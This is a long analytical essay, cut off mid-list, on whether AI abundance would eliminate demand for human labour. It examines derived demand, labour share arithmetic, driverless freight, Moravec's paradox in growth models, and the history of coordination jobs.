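# Would Abundance Make Human Labour Unnecessary?

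## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

The fear that machines will leave people without work is at least two centuries old. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery over it in the early nineteenth century, and John Maynard Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour working week in 1930. So far, paid work has continued despite these fears. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, gives the usual explanation, which is that machines push people out of some tasks but raise the demand for them at others, and that those who worried kept underestimating the new demand. Susskind, a professor of business at Gresham College in London, thinks this pattern need not continue for ever. The leaders of the large technology companies now say that within five to ten years they will build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every economically useful task. If they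 do, Susskind argues, the demand for human work could shrink away.

Abundance, in this debate, is a state in which an economy can produce most goods at very low cost. Some goods would still have a price, and some, such as beachfront land, would still be scarce. An abundant economy has a very large surplus, which is output beyond what its people need for subsistence, and the practical worry is how people would get a share of it. Wages have been the main way so far, a point raised in Autor, Korinek and Sarin's *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?* (2026), a New York Times round table. If machines do the producing, people may need another way to get their share.

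### The claim that abundance ends work

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, is probably the best-known proponent of the claim. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said, "My prediction is that work will be optional." Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes his estimate of when this would happen as "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that". According to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*, Musk compared future work to growing vegetables, which some people do because they enjoy it, even though they could buy them in a shop. He predicted that millions of robots would do the producing and that money would eventually stop being relevant.

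Musk has made both stronger and weaker claims than this. In 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that there would come a point "where no job is needed". Project Syndicate's *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* (2023) set out to rebut that claim. At the White House on 29 September 2026 Musk still expected an "age of abundance", but on employment he went no further than "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed", according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026). Kanchwala's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (2026) reports that he also noted there that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong.

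Tao Lin, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, holds a much bleaker version and thinks it very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes this remark to attack it. Lin thinks superhuman AI could arrive by late 2027, though *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that robotics and infrastructure might delay the replacement of workers.

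The predictions that work will become optional and that people will become unemployable push pay in opposite directions, though both tend to be described as the end of work. Someone with a large inheritance finds work optional today but is still employable. If everybody were in that position, employers would have to offer more to attract workers. Economists call the least a person will accept the reservation wage, and Faster, Please!'s *The End of Work?* (2026) suggests that extreme abundance could raise reservation wages so far that the labour market shrinks because people choose not to work. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expects something like this. Murray-Sterzel (2026), in *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck*, reports his forecast of a labour shortage in which "It's going to actually be difficult to hire people". By contrast, someone who is unemployable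 in Lin's sense can't find work by asking for less, because no buyer wants the work at any price worth accepting.

People could stop working because they no longer need the money, or because nobody will pay them to work. The argument over abundance is mostly about whether buyers would still want human work, whatever the workers would prefer.

### The argument that demand for labour would last

The case against the end of work runs roughly as follows.

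1. Cheap goods do not distribute themselves. Somebody or something still has to move them, match them to the people who want them, and choose what to make in the first place.
2. People want more than subsistence, so they spend the money they save on cheap goods on something else.
3. Paid people will do some of the work that all this moving, matching, choosing and new spending calls for.
4. So demand for human labour persists.

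The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* gives a popular version of the argument, based on the history of farming. Agriculture employed about 70 per cent of American workers in the mid-nineteenth century and now employs 2 per cent. If no new jobs had appeared since 1840, the other 68 per cent would have no work. Instead, food became about ten times more affordable for blue-collar workers over the last century, and people spent the savings on things their great-grandparents would have found absurd, from pet therapy to "plant nannies" who visit and photograph houseplants while the owners are away. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that the quantity of work is fixed, so that any work a machine takes on is lost to workers.

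That is all good evidence for premise 2. Writers tend to assume premise 3 without giving evidence for it. The Daily Economy says consumers have more left to spend, "thus funding more and more niche forms of employment". The Project Syndicate piece says higher incomes will raise demand for goods and services, "which in turn will increase the need for workers". Both move from more spending to more employment, and that step is premise 3. For most of history nobody had to defend it, because no machine could draft a contract or calm a frightened dog, so anyone who wanted those things had to hire a person. But that depended on the limits of the machines of the time, which AI may remove.

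### Derived demand, tasks and jobs

Employers mostly want what workers do rather than workers themselves, although it can look otherwise. In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht gives the example of a restaurant, which wants someone to take orders, reassure customers and put mistakes right, not waiters as such. Demand for labour is in this sense derived demand, meaning that it exists only because buyers want what the labour produces.

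A cheaper machine affects a firm's derived demand for labour in two ways. The firm uses fewer workers for each unit it makes (the substitution effect), but its prices also fall, so it sells more and needs more workers to make the extra units (the scale effect). If power looms halve the labour needed for a yard of cloth and the lower price triples sales, the mills need 50% more workers. In early textiles, employment rose for decades as labour per yard fell, until people had about as much cloth as they wanted and further automation began to cut jobs.

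The optimistic case depends on the scale effect, which creates work only if each extra yard of cloth still needs human labour. Once a yard takes no labour to make, even tripling sales adds no work.

The second distinction is between a job and a task. A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a lawyer's job also involves judgement, the client's trust and responsibility for the outcome. Showing that AI can perform a task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI can do the job. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT labour economist David Autor distinguishes two possible effects of software taking over part of a job. In ride-hailing, it removed the expertise and left the labour, because drivers no longer need to know the streets but somebody still has to drive. In accounting, it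 took over the supporting chores and left the expertise.

Bundling protects workers as long as machines cannot do something in the bundle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all economically valuable work, using robots for physical work, so in the limit machines could do everything in the bundle. Definitions differ a little. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute (computing capacity, together with its chips and energy) into any kind of useful work. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* sets a higher bar, requiring machines to do every economically useful task more productively than people do.

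On either definition, people won't necessarily use a machine for a task just because it can do it. Susskind gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than a person, which hardly anyone buys because a human cleaner costs far less. Compute is also finite at any given moment, so a data centre that uses its capacity for one task gives up other uses of it. If this opportunity cost is high enough, an employer may sensibly hire a person for a task that a machine does better.

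(The same gap between "can" and "will" works against people too. Werdmuller's complaint about Lin is that AI does not have to be better than a worker to take the job. It has to be good enough, and cheap enough that a manager sees a profit in the swap.)

### Demand for a task is not demand for a person

Horses are the standard illustration. For centuries, inventions such as the canal made horses more productive without making them redundant. Railways took over some of their tasks, but new ones turned up elsewhere. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* argues that demand for horse work kept growing until a general substitute, the internal combustion engine, arrived and horse employment plummeted. People wanted more hauling and ploughing than ever, but that demand did not protect horses' employment.

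Susskind makes the same complaint about human work and calls the mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". In the argument, quoted by HRM Online, he accepts that technology increases the amount of work to be done, but says people will not necessarily be best placed to do the added work. Satellite navigation, for example, makes a human ride-hailing driver better today, but in a driverless car it makes the car better instead.

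Restrepo's model shows that premise 3 can fail even if we largely grant premise 1. Restrepo calls tasks "bottleneck work" if they must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. The suggested examples include "decision making, logistics and delivery". This is nearly a restatement of premise 1, since an economy cannot keep growing without moving its goods and deciding what to make. But in the model, given AGI and enough compute, automation eventually reaches all these tasks. People may still do some of them alongside machines, though growth no longer depends on human work. Autor's slides present the good news that "There is plenty of work" alongside the bad news that "it doesn't matter whether or not humans do this work".

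Premise 3 could still be true, but it needs an argument of its own. *What will remain for people to do* offers three. People might keep the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those they can do at a lower opportunity cost than the machines, even if the machines are better at them. Buyers might prefer a person for some things, as spectators still watch human chess players whom any good program would easily beat. And some decisions might seem to call for a human being's moral judgement. Comparative advantage, unlike a preference for people, applies even if buyers don't care who does the work.

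If AI became better than people at everything, goods might become very cheap, but they would not be free, because land, energy and compute would still have owners and prices. A person with no income could not buy even cheap things. The Daily Economy is therefore wrong to conclude that everything would be free and that worrying about unemployment would make no sense.

### Four meanings of "unnecessary"

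A good deal of the disagreement comes from people using one word for four situations:

- There are no jobs. Nobody will pay for human work at any wage.
- There are jobs, but wages are too low to live on.
- The labour share is near zero. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work, as opposed to income from owning capital, land or compute.
- Nobody would miss the work. People have jobs and earn money, but if they all stayed at home the economy would carry on much as before.

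Almost any of these can be true without the others. Musk's "no job is needed" sounds like a forecast of no jobs at all, but he went on to tell Sunak, "You can have a job if you want a job", which is closer to work that nobody would miss. Lin's "unemployable" fits either of the first two. Restrepo's model ends with a labour share of zero and with work that (as the paper's title has it) nobody would miss, yet people in it have jobs and earn more on average than before AGI. Susskind warns that people could keep some tasks but be unable to make a living from them.

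A model that determines total labour income may still not determine which of these has happened. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy (2026)* tracks total labour income as the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards nothing. This shrinkage lowers labour income. Tools that make the remaining workers more productive raise it, and growth in the capital and machine labour around them can too, so the outcome depends on whether the shrinkage or these gains are faster. Whether a collapse in labour income would mean fewer jobs or less income per job depends on a further assumption about how the remaining tasks are divided among jobs.

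People most often confuse a falling labour share with falling wages. An economy of ten workers can illustrate the difference, with all amounts in real terms.

| | Today | Later, with fast growth | Later, with slow growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| Total pay | 60 | 120 | 36 |
| Pay per worker | 6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 880 | 264 |

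In both futures the labour share falls to a fifth of what it was. With fast growth each worker's pay still doubles, because total income has grown tenfold. With slow growth pay drops by 40 per cent. If the number of workers is fixed, pay rises when total income grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks by. The owners do very well in both futures. With fast growth their income grows 22-fold while the workers' doubles, which might matter a great deal politically even though nobody is poorer. So you can't tell from a falling labour share alone whether workers are getting richer or poorer. You also need to know how fast the economy is growing.

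### What zero demand for labour would require

Albrecht takes the most literal of the four meanings, no jobs, and works out what it would require. The method comes from Wassily Leontief, who built his career on tracing purchases back through the industries that supply them. Leontief himself worried in the early 1980s about machines replacing workers. A cup of coffee takes the work of a barista, and also of a roaster, a trucker, a farmer and whoever built the truck. Embodied labour is all the human work in a purchase, counted back through its whole supply chain. Demand for labour would be zero only if every product that anyone buys had no embodied labour. A cup of coffee would have to involve no barista, no designer of the espresso machine and no cleaner at the factory that assembled it.

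This condition is more demanding than "AI can do my job". Total demand for labour depends on how much people spend, how much of that spending goes to goods and services that involve human work, and how much human work those goods and services require. AI can replace all the workers in some industries while spending moves to others that still employ people.

The sum behind this is a weighted average. If a fraction *s* of all spending goes to some product, and a fraction *h* of its price pays for embodied labour, the product contributes *s* × *h* to the labour share, and adding up over all products gives the total. Albrecht supposes that AI takes 85 per cent of the economy, including software, law, medicine, logistics and most management, and that human labour there falls to nothing. The remaining 15 per cent of spending goes to things that are at least 30 per cent human labour, such as elder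 care, live performance, skilled trades and therapy. Then the labour share is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

In the table above, labour starts with 60 per cent of total income. If its share fell to 4.5 per cent, total income would have to grow about thirteenfold for the same workers to earn what they do today. With more growth than that, they would earn more.

The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are assumptions. Albrecht calls 4.5 per cent "the absolute lowest possible bound", but it is a lower bound only if one accepts the 15 and 30 per cent behind it. Halving both lowers the bound to about 1.1 per cent, and setting either to zero removes it. No data exist on what people would buy in an economy with AGI, and Musk expects robots to take over at least one item on Albrecht's list of human-intensive work that would remain, surgery. The bound is therefore useful for illustrating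 how far the inputs would have to fall before labour demand vanished, but it doesn't predict that labour demand will persist.

Zero is also an odd threshold, since demand for horses never fell that far. Albrecht asks whether people will go the way of horses, and he takes that to mean demand for labour falling to zero. But the United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920 and still kept roughly 3 million farm horses and mules in 1960. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet's reassurance that "Some horses will always have to be kept", which was true.

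## Transport and delivery: getting goods to the people who want them

A washing machine is of little use until it reaches a household and is installed. Someone or something has to transport it, store it, sell it to a shop, sell it again to a household, take it from a local depot to the customer's door (last-mile delivery), install it, and repair it when it breaks. Cheaper manufacturing doesn't remove any of these steps, and producing more machines adds to the work at each one.

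The first premise of the case for lasting labour demand is that cheap goods do not distribute themselves. This is literally true of physical goods, and it matters a good deal for prices.

### How far free production would lower prices

Call what the customer finally pays the delivered price, and suppose that production accounts for a fraction *s* of it. If production becomes *k* times cheaper, and everything after the factory gate costs what it did before, then

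new price = old price × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

As *k* grows, the last term shrinks to nothing. Even free production therefore lowers the delivered price by *s* at most. (Programmers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part's share of the running time.)

The *Food Dollar*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, divides US spending on domestically produced food into a farm share, which is what farms receive for their crops and animals, and a marketing share, which covers everything after that. In 2024 farms received 11.8 cents of each dollar, down from 12.1 cents the year before. If farmers had given away everything they produced, a $100 food bill would have come to $88.20. If they had charged a tenth of the price, it would have come to $89.38, so most of the possible saving doesn't require farm products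 to be free.

Free farm products would cut grocery bills by a larger percentage than restaurant bills. The farm share was 18.5 cents of each dollar spent on groceries and 7.1 cents of each dollar spent on food away from home, such as restaurant meals, where the customer also pays for cooking and serving.

The other 88.2 cents cover more than distribution, because "marketing" here includes processing. The work of flour mills and bakeries counts as marketing, though most people would call it production. Counting it as production would make *s* larger. Subtracting what farms pay other industries for things like fuel and fertiliser would make *s* smaller, since the farm share measures gross returns. After those payments, farms added 6.7 cents of value to the 2024 food dollar.

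The formula also holds costs beyond the farm gate fixed, which is reasonable if only farming gets cheaper but much less so under general abundance. If machines also make lorries, diesel and warehouse shelving cheaply, moving food gets cheaper too. The delivered price would then be mostly the pay of the people who distribute the food, along with rent for land and other things that nobody can make more of.

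That remaining pay is the part of the price that supports jobs, but it also gives businesses a reason to automate. Cutting costs after the farm gate by about 13 per cent would save shoppers as much as making farm products free. Once production is cheap, most of the cost is in distribution, so businesses hoping to undercut rivals will look for savings there next.

### The people who do this work now

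American retail, wholesale, transport and warehousing firms had about 28.2 million jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is 18 per cent of non-farm payroll jobs and more than twice the number in manufacturing. The figures are preliminary and seasonally adjusted.

| | Jobs, October 2026 | Change since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
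| Retail | 15.50 million | +63,000 |
| Wholesale | 6.07 million | +14,000 |
| Transport and warehousing | 6.64 million | +17,000 |
| *of which* trucking | 1.47 million | −1,000 |
| *of which* warehousing and storage | 1.84 million | −1,000 |
| *of which* couriers and messengers | 1.11 million | +10,000 |

Employees earned an average of $26.55 an hour in retail, $32.74 in transport and warehousing, and $39.99 in wholesale, compared with $38.00 across the private sector.

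Trucking and warehousing employment barely changed over the year, parcel delivery firms hired, and nothing in the table looks like a collapse. November was slightly worse. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that transport and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs and retail lost 6,000, but these losses are too small to read much into.

At present, goods must be moved, and people do most of that work. Whether the need to move goods creates a need for human labour depends on what machines can do.

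### Where the machines have got to

Long-distance trucking looks like the easiest part of freight to automate. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the job as mostly driving down a highway along a known route. Automating it still took far longer than investors expected, and a string of start-ups failed in the early 2020s.

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving systems, began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. By June 2026 its vehicles had driven 440,000 miles autonomously, according to Paxton. A month later Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks with cheaper hardware, which is designed to last a million miles, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge,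 2026). That is more than twice the distance all of Aurora's vehicles had driven autonomously by June.

Companies plan to run many more driverless trucks than they have so far. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Roush, the engineering firm producing them, wants to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have launched a competing service in Texas, and that Kodiak, another developer, is focusing on highway driving first. In August, California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the rules behind the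 permits repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

(If the union got a law that required a person in every cab, drivers would keep their jobs. But then the demand for drivers would come from the law. The need to move freight would be the same either way.)

American rules allow a truck driver at most 11 hours at the wheel before a long break, so a driverless truck that can run day and night might do the work of two drivers. A thousand such trucks would replace about 0.14 per cent of the trucking industry's 1.47 million jobs, too few to notice in the monthly statistics. Replacing all the jobs would take about 735,000 trucks, assuming that every job is a driving job, which overstates the number of drivers. Building that many would take more than seven centuries at a steady 1,000 a year, but only ten years if output doubled every year.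 Flat employment in 2026 is therefore compatible with almost any future, although any vehicle maker would find it hard to keep doubling output for ten years.

Robotaxis are further along. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has sold driverless rides to the public since 2020, starting in Phoenix, and had roughly 2,500 cars by late 2025. The payroll figures above are a poor measure of how robotaxis affect jobs, because the survey leaves out the self-employed, including most ride-hailing drivers.

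Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of these robots carry whole shelves to workers, who no longer have to walk to them but still pick out the items. Picking one soft, oddly shaped object out of a crowded bin is much harder for a machine than rolling across a flat floor. Pavement delivery robots, of which the largest operators each had around 2,000 in 2025, also need people at both ends of the trip. Someone at the restaurant puts the meal in, and the customer comes down to the street to take it out.

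That customer is doing a small part of the delivery without pay. Shifting tasks to customers is an old way of eliminating paid work without advanced machinery. Grocers' clerks used to fetch each item from behind the counter, until Piggly Wiggly opened a self-service shop in Memphis in 1916 and had customers collect their own goods from the aisles. Flat-pack furniture similarly shifted assembly from paid workers to buyers.

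### The human work that remains

Driverless vehicles still need human support. Remote assistants help when a vehicle encounters something it can't interpret, such as a police officer waving traffic across a junction. They typically advise the vehicle rather than steer it. Technicians inspect, clean and repair the vehicles, and dock workers load and unload them. Some of the remaining tasks are small. Waymo, for example, has paid delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut car doors that passengers left open.

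These jobs mean that driverless freight still has some embodied labour in it, but there may be few of them per mile. Suppose a freight company needs one remote assistant for every twenty drivers it used to employ. To keep the same number of people in work, it would have to move twenty times as much freight. Trucks already move over 30 million tons of goods a day across the United States, by Paxton's figure. Twenty times that is 600 million tons, or nearly two tons a day for every person in the country. People want far more than subsistence, but it is hard to see how they could use that much.

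Loading and repair are more likely than remote assistance to keep needing people, because each extra truckload has to be loaded and each extra truck needs its own repairs. If machines can't do those tasks, the work grows with the freight. The case for people in transport therefore depends on the claim that some physical work will remain hard to automate long after machines can do the rest.

### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

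The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Mathematics and logic take fairly little computation, while seeing, walking and gripping, which a small child does without thinking, take an enormous amount. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's account of growth under AGI, in which machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, including logistics.

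The amount of any task that gets done in the model is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human work devoted to it, *Q* is the compute devoted to it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Bara makes *α* far higher for physical tasks than for cognitive ones. The estimates behind this put reasoning by a language model at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, and tasks such as dexterous handling at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸.

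Now suppose that total compute has a ceiling. Say the ceiling is 1,000 units, and replacing an hour of loading takes 10 units. Machines could then supply at most 100 hours of loading, even if the economy gave them every chip it had. If it needs 150 hours, people must do at least 50. In practice they would do more, because the chips have other uses. And if loading is essential, so that growth elsewhere keeps raising the value of another hour of it, then no sensible allocation leaves it undone. People keep the task. (Bara's formal version starts from the human labour that an efficient economy ends up giving to the task, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Starting from the hours needed avoids that.)

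Bara models pay in a more extreme case, in which compute grows without limit but can never do some essential physical task. The model combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard form in which each input always earns a fixed fraction of total income. If physical work's fraction is one half, the labour share settles permanently at one half, and wages rise with the economy. That would be very good for workers, but it follows largely from the choice of formula. If machines' cognitive output could replace physical work slightly more easily than Cobb–Douglas allows, the labour share would drift towards zero as compute grew, and if slightly less easily, towards one.

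The protection fails if compute keeps growing and *α* is finite. Enough compute will then eventually exist to do all of the task, however expensive it is. If compute starts at *Q*₀ and grows at a continuous rate *g*, the wait is

*t* = ln(*αL*/*Q*₀)/*g*.

In Bara's numerical example, machines become able to do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92 years. The labour share is about one half between those two points and falls to zero after the second.

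The 92-year estimate is too unreliable to plan around. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI compute as about 10²² operations per second, but the example starts from 10²² per year, which is about 32 million times less. Using the larger figure and changing nothing else cuts the wait for physical work from 92 years to about six. The example also has only half a million full-time workers to replace. With the larger compute figure and the 28 million workers in American distribution, the wait would be about 26 years. Doubling the growth rate of compute would halve any of these estimates. The model is useful for showing what the answer depends on, but it can't predict when anything will happen.

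Of the two escape routes, infinite *α* is hard to believe for anything in transport. Bara suggests that energy or the need to react in real time might impose a fundamental limit, but a removal man carries a sofa up a flight of stairs in real time, using less power than a kettle. So a machine that does the job with finite compute is physically possible, even if nobody knows how to build it yet. A ceiling on compute is easier to believe, since chips need energy and land, and both are limited. But the ceiling matters only if it is low compared with the compute needed for the physical work people want done, and that requirement falls as engineers find more efficient methods.

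"Physical" is also too broad a category. Driving is physical work, and its *α* is evidently low enough for Aurora to run a business on highways. Stairs, cluttered loading docks and the pipes behind somebody's washing machine are harder, partly because no two are alike. Robots also need hands and motors, which cost money and wear out, but the model treats all of that as compute. Moravec's paradox probably supports the prediction that installers' and repairers' jobs will outlast those of long-haul drivers, but it gives no reason to think they will last for ever.

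### Scarce roads and scarce drivers

Even if machines did all the carrying, transport could stay expensive without requiring human workers, because space is limited. Roads have only so many lanes, ports have only so many berths, and delivery drones would have to share the air above a city.

Suppose a bridge can carry 1,000 trucks an hour and is always full. Shippers pay $100 a trip, of which $40 goes to the driver, $30 to fuel and the truck, and $30 to the bridge's owner as a toll. If a trip cost any more, fewer than 1,000 trucks an hour would cross. When trucks no longer need drivers, the trip costs $40 less and more shippers want to cross, but the bridge can't carry any more trucks. The owner can raise the toll to $70, which brings demand back down to 1,000 trucks an hour. Shippers then pay $100, as before, and the $40 that was the driver's wage goes to the bridge's owner.

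Something like this already happens at crowded airports. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of take-off and landing slots at Heathrow. The price was high because slots are scarce, and self-flying aircraft would not have lowered it. People could build another bridge or runway, which might employ builders for a while if machines weren't doing that work too.

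## Coordination: matching many producers to many users

Coordination is the work of finding out who can make what, who needs it and on what terms, and then continually keeping everyone's plans consistent. Before a truck sets off with a load of washing machines, someone has to find out which factory has machines to spare, which shop wants them and what the shop will pay. If the factory burns down, the shop needs another supplier and its customers need a new delivery date.

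More production seems to require more coordination. A thousand producers and a thousand users form a million possible pairs, and ten times as many of each form a hundred million. An economy might therefore employ more coordinators as it becomes more productive. The United States between 1870 and 1970 is a useful test case because its output per worker grew enormously.

### The cost of using a market

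In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because dealing in a market is costly. In principle, a person who wanted to build cars could do without employees and make a new deal every morning with each welder and painter. But the car maker would have to find the welders, haggle with them and check their welds each time. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm avoids some of them by hiring a welder for years at a time and putting a manager in charge. The manager costs money too, so a firm stops growing at about the point where organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it in.

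In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, Wallis and North (1986) estimated how much of the economy went on transaction costs. They defined a buyer's transaction costs as whatever the buyer spends that the seller does not receive, and a seller's as the costs the seller would avoid by selling to himself. For a house, these include the estate agent, the lawyers, the advertising and the weekends a couple spends looking at houses. Nobody records those weekends, so the estimates cover only costs that somebody pays for in a market.

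They added up three things:

- everything spent on wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance and real estate;
- the pay of managers, clerks, foremen, sales staff, lawyers, guards and similar workers in all other private industries;
- the government's share, with a high estimate that includes all defence spending and a low one that includes only the pay of soldiers and of coordinating staff.

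They left out transport because they counted it as part of production, reasoning that a sofa in a living room is a different product from a sofa in a shop.

On this definition, the transaction sector grew from 24–26 per cent of gross national product in 1870 to 47–55 per cent in 1970. The private part grew by about 18 percentage points, of which shops and wholesalers contributed only two. Finance, insurance and real estate contributed eight, and coordinating staff inside factories, mines and other firms whose main business was something else contributed another eight. The share of American workers in coordinating jobs rose from 15 per cent in 1900 to 38 per cent in 1970, and the number of clerks rose from under 0.9 million to 14.2 million.

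In a comment published with Wallis and North's chapter, the economic historian Lance Davis objected that the result depends on who counts as a coordinator. Perhaps farmers should count as managers, since they run businesses, and some clerks should not count as coordinators, since they arguably help to make the product. With both changes, the share of coordinating jobs falls from 32 per cent in 1900 to 22 per cent in 1970. Davis made the two changes together, but the effect of each can be calculated from the same data.

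| Who counts as a coordinator | 1900 | 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original definition | 15% | 38% |
| Farmers added | 35% | 40% |
| Clerks removed | 12% | 20% |
| Farmers added and clerks removed | 32% | 22% |

Only the last row shows a decline in coordination's share of jobs. Farmers affect this result more than clerks do, because their number fell from nearly six million in 1900 to fewer than one and a half million in 1970. But counting farmers as full-time managers surely overstates how much managing they did, since most of them spent their days in the field. The number of coordinators rose on all four definitions, and nearly doubled even on Davis's. So coordination employed more people as production grew more efficient, although its share of jobs may have risen much less than the headline figures suggest.

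Wallis and North suggest three reasons. People increasingly traded with strangers, which takes more checking and more detailed contracts than trading with neighbours. Large factories needed a steady flow of materials in and products out, which somebody had to arrange, and government regulation grew. They admit they have no conclusive proof of any of these.

Spending more on coordination can also be a way of making goods cheaper. Davis gives the example of a firm that has to make two widgets for every one it sells, because it must keep a large stock. If a widget costs $1 to make, each sale costs the firm $2. Then a warehouse company starts holding stock for many firms at once and charges 50 cents a sale. The cost of a sale falls to $1.50, while coordination goes from none of the cost to a third of it. (Not every employer saw it this way. Henry Ford allegedly tried to control office costs by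 firing alternate rows of accountants.)

### What computers did to the coordinators

Ivanova reports in *Transaction Costs as Measurement of Institutionally Led Structural Changes* that researchers have since applied the method to Australia, Argentina, New Zealand, Poland and Bulgaria. For the United States, job counts give a rough idea of what happened after 1970. The table compares the 1970 census figures with those for March 2026 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted*.

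| Share of all workers | 1970 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, business and finance staff | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Sales workers | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Clerks and office support | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| Total | 34.4% | 37.9% |

The categories don't match exactly, since the 1970 figures count cashiers as clerks, for example, and the 2026 figures count them as sales workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), based on a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, gives a total of 34 per cent. Either way, after half a century of computers, coordinating work makes up about the same share of jobs as before, or slightly more.

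(A looser measure points the same way. Antioch, in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, estimates that persuading people made up 26 per cent of American work in 1993 and 30 per cent in 2009. The estimate assumes, for instance, that managers spend three quarters of their time persuading, and nobody has measured that.)

Although the total has been stable, who does the work has changed greatly. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, from the economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, uses a narrower definition of office support and finds that it peaked at 12.7 per cent of workers in 1980 and fell to 6.8 per cent in 2022. Deming explains the rise and fall by comparing the typewriter with the personal computer. The typewriter made written records much cheaper, so firms wanted many more of them, and each one still needed a typist. Typists and secretaries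 went from under 0.5 per cent of workers in 1900 to 3 per cent in 1950. The personal computer made records cheaper again, and firms now keep vastly more of them than in 1950, but a computer can copy, file and find them without a clerk.

Machines have already replaced one group of coordinators, telephone operators, whose job was to connect callers to the people they wanted to reach. Between 1910 and 1940 AT&T adopted mechanical switching, and the operators lost their jobs even though people went on making calls. The young women who would have become operators were no worse off, because they became typists and secretaries instead, coordinating jobs that happened to still need people.

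Managers and analysts have filled that role since 1980. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) finds that secretarial and back-office jobs have more than halved as a share of American jobs since 1990, while management and business analysis have grown rapidly. Some of that growth may be title inflation, with supervisors now called managers, but much of it seems real. It also makes economic sense, because firms that had paid people to collect scarce information needed people to interpret it once they had too much. Whether firms will keep paying people to do this depends on whether AI can do it too.

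### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Friedrich Hayek's well-known argument against central planning seems to imply that coordination will always need people on the spot. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes by the hour. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that people can act on it without being able to write it down.

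Prices get round this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users start to economise. None of them needs to know about the mine, and nobody needs to know who all the users are. Each user uses local knowledge that a planner would lack to decide how to economise, for example that aluminium would work just as well for a particular part.

### How AI could move decisions to the centre

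In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both obstacles Hayek saw, because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can own and can process far more data than any group of people could. They model how this would change who controls what.

In a simple example, a headquarters and two café managers first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by Shapley value, meaning each receives what it contributes, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined the business. A manager who owns the café could do better without headquarters and so gets a larger payment, which gives them a reason to put in more effort.

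Let *v* be the value that a little more of a manager's effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and that one café. Let *λ* be the factor by which this value grows if headquarters directs both cafés together, and *α* the fraction of it that the manager could achieve alone. The manager's reward for extra effort then includes

- *λv*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, or
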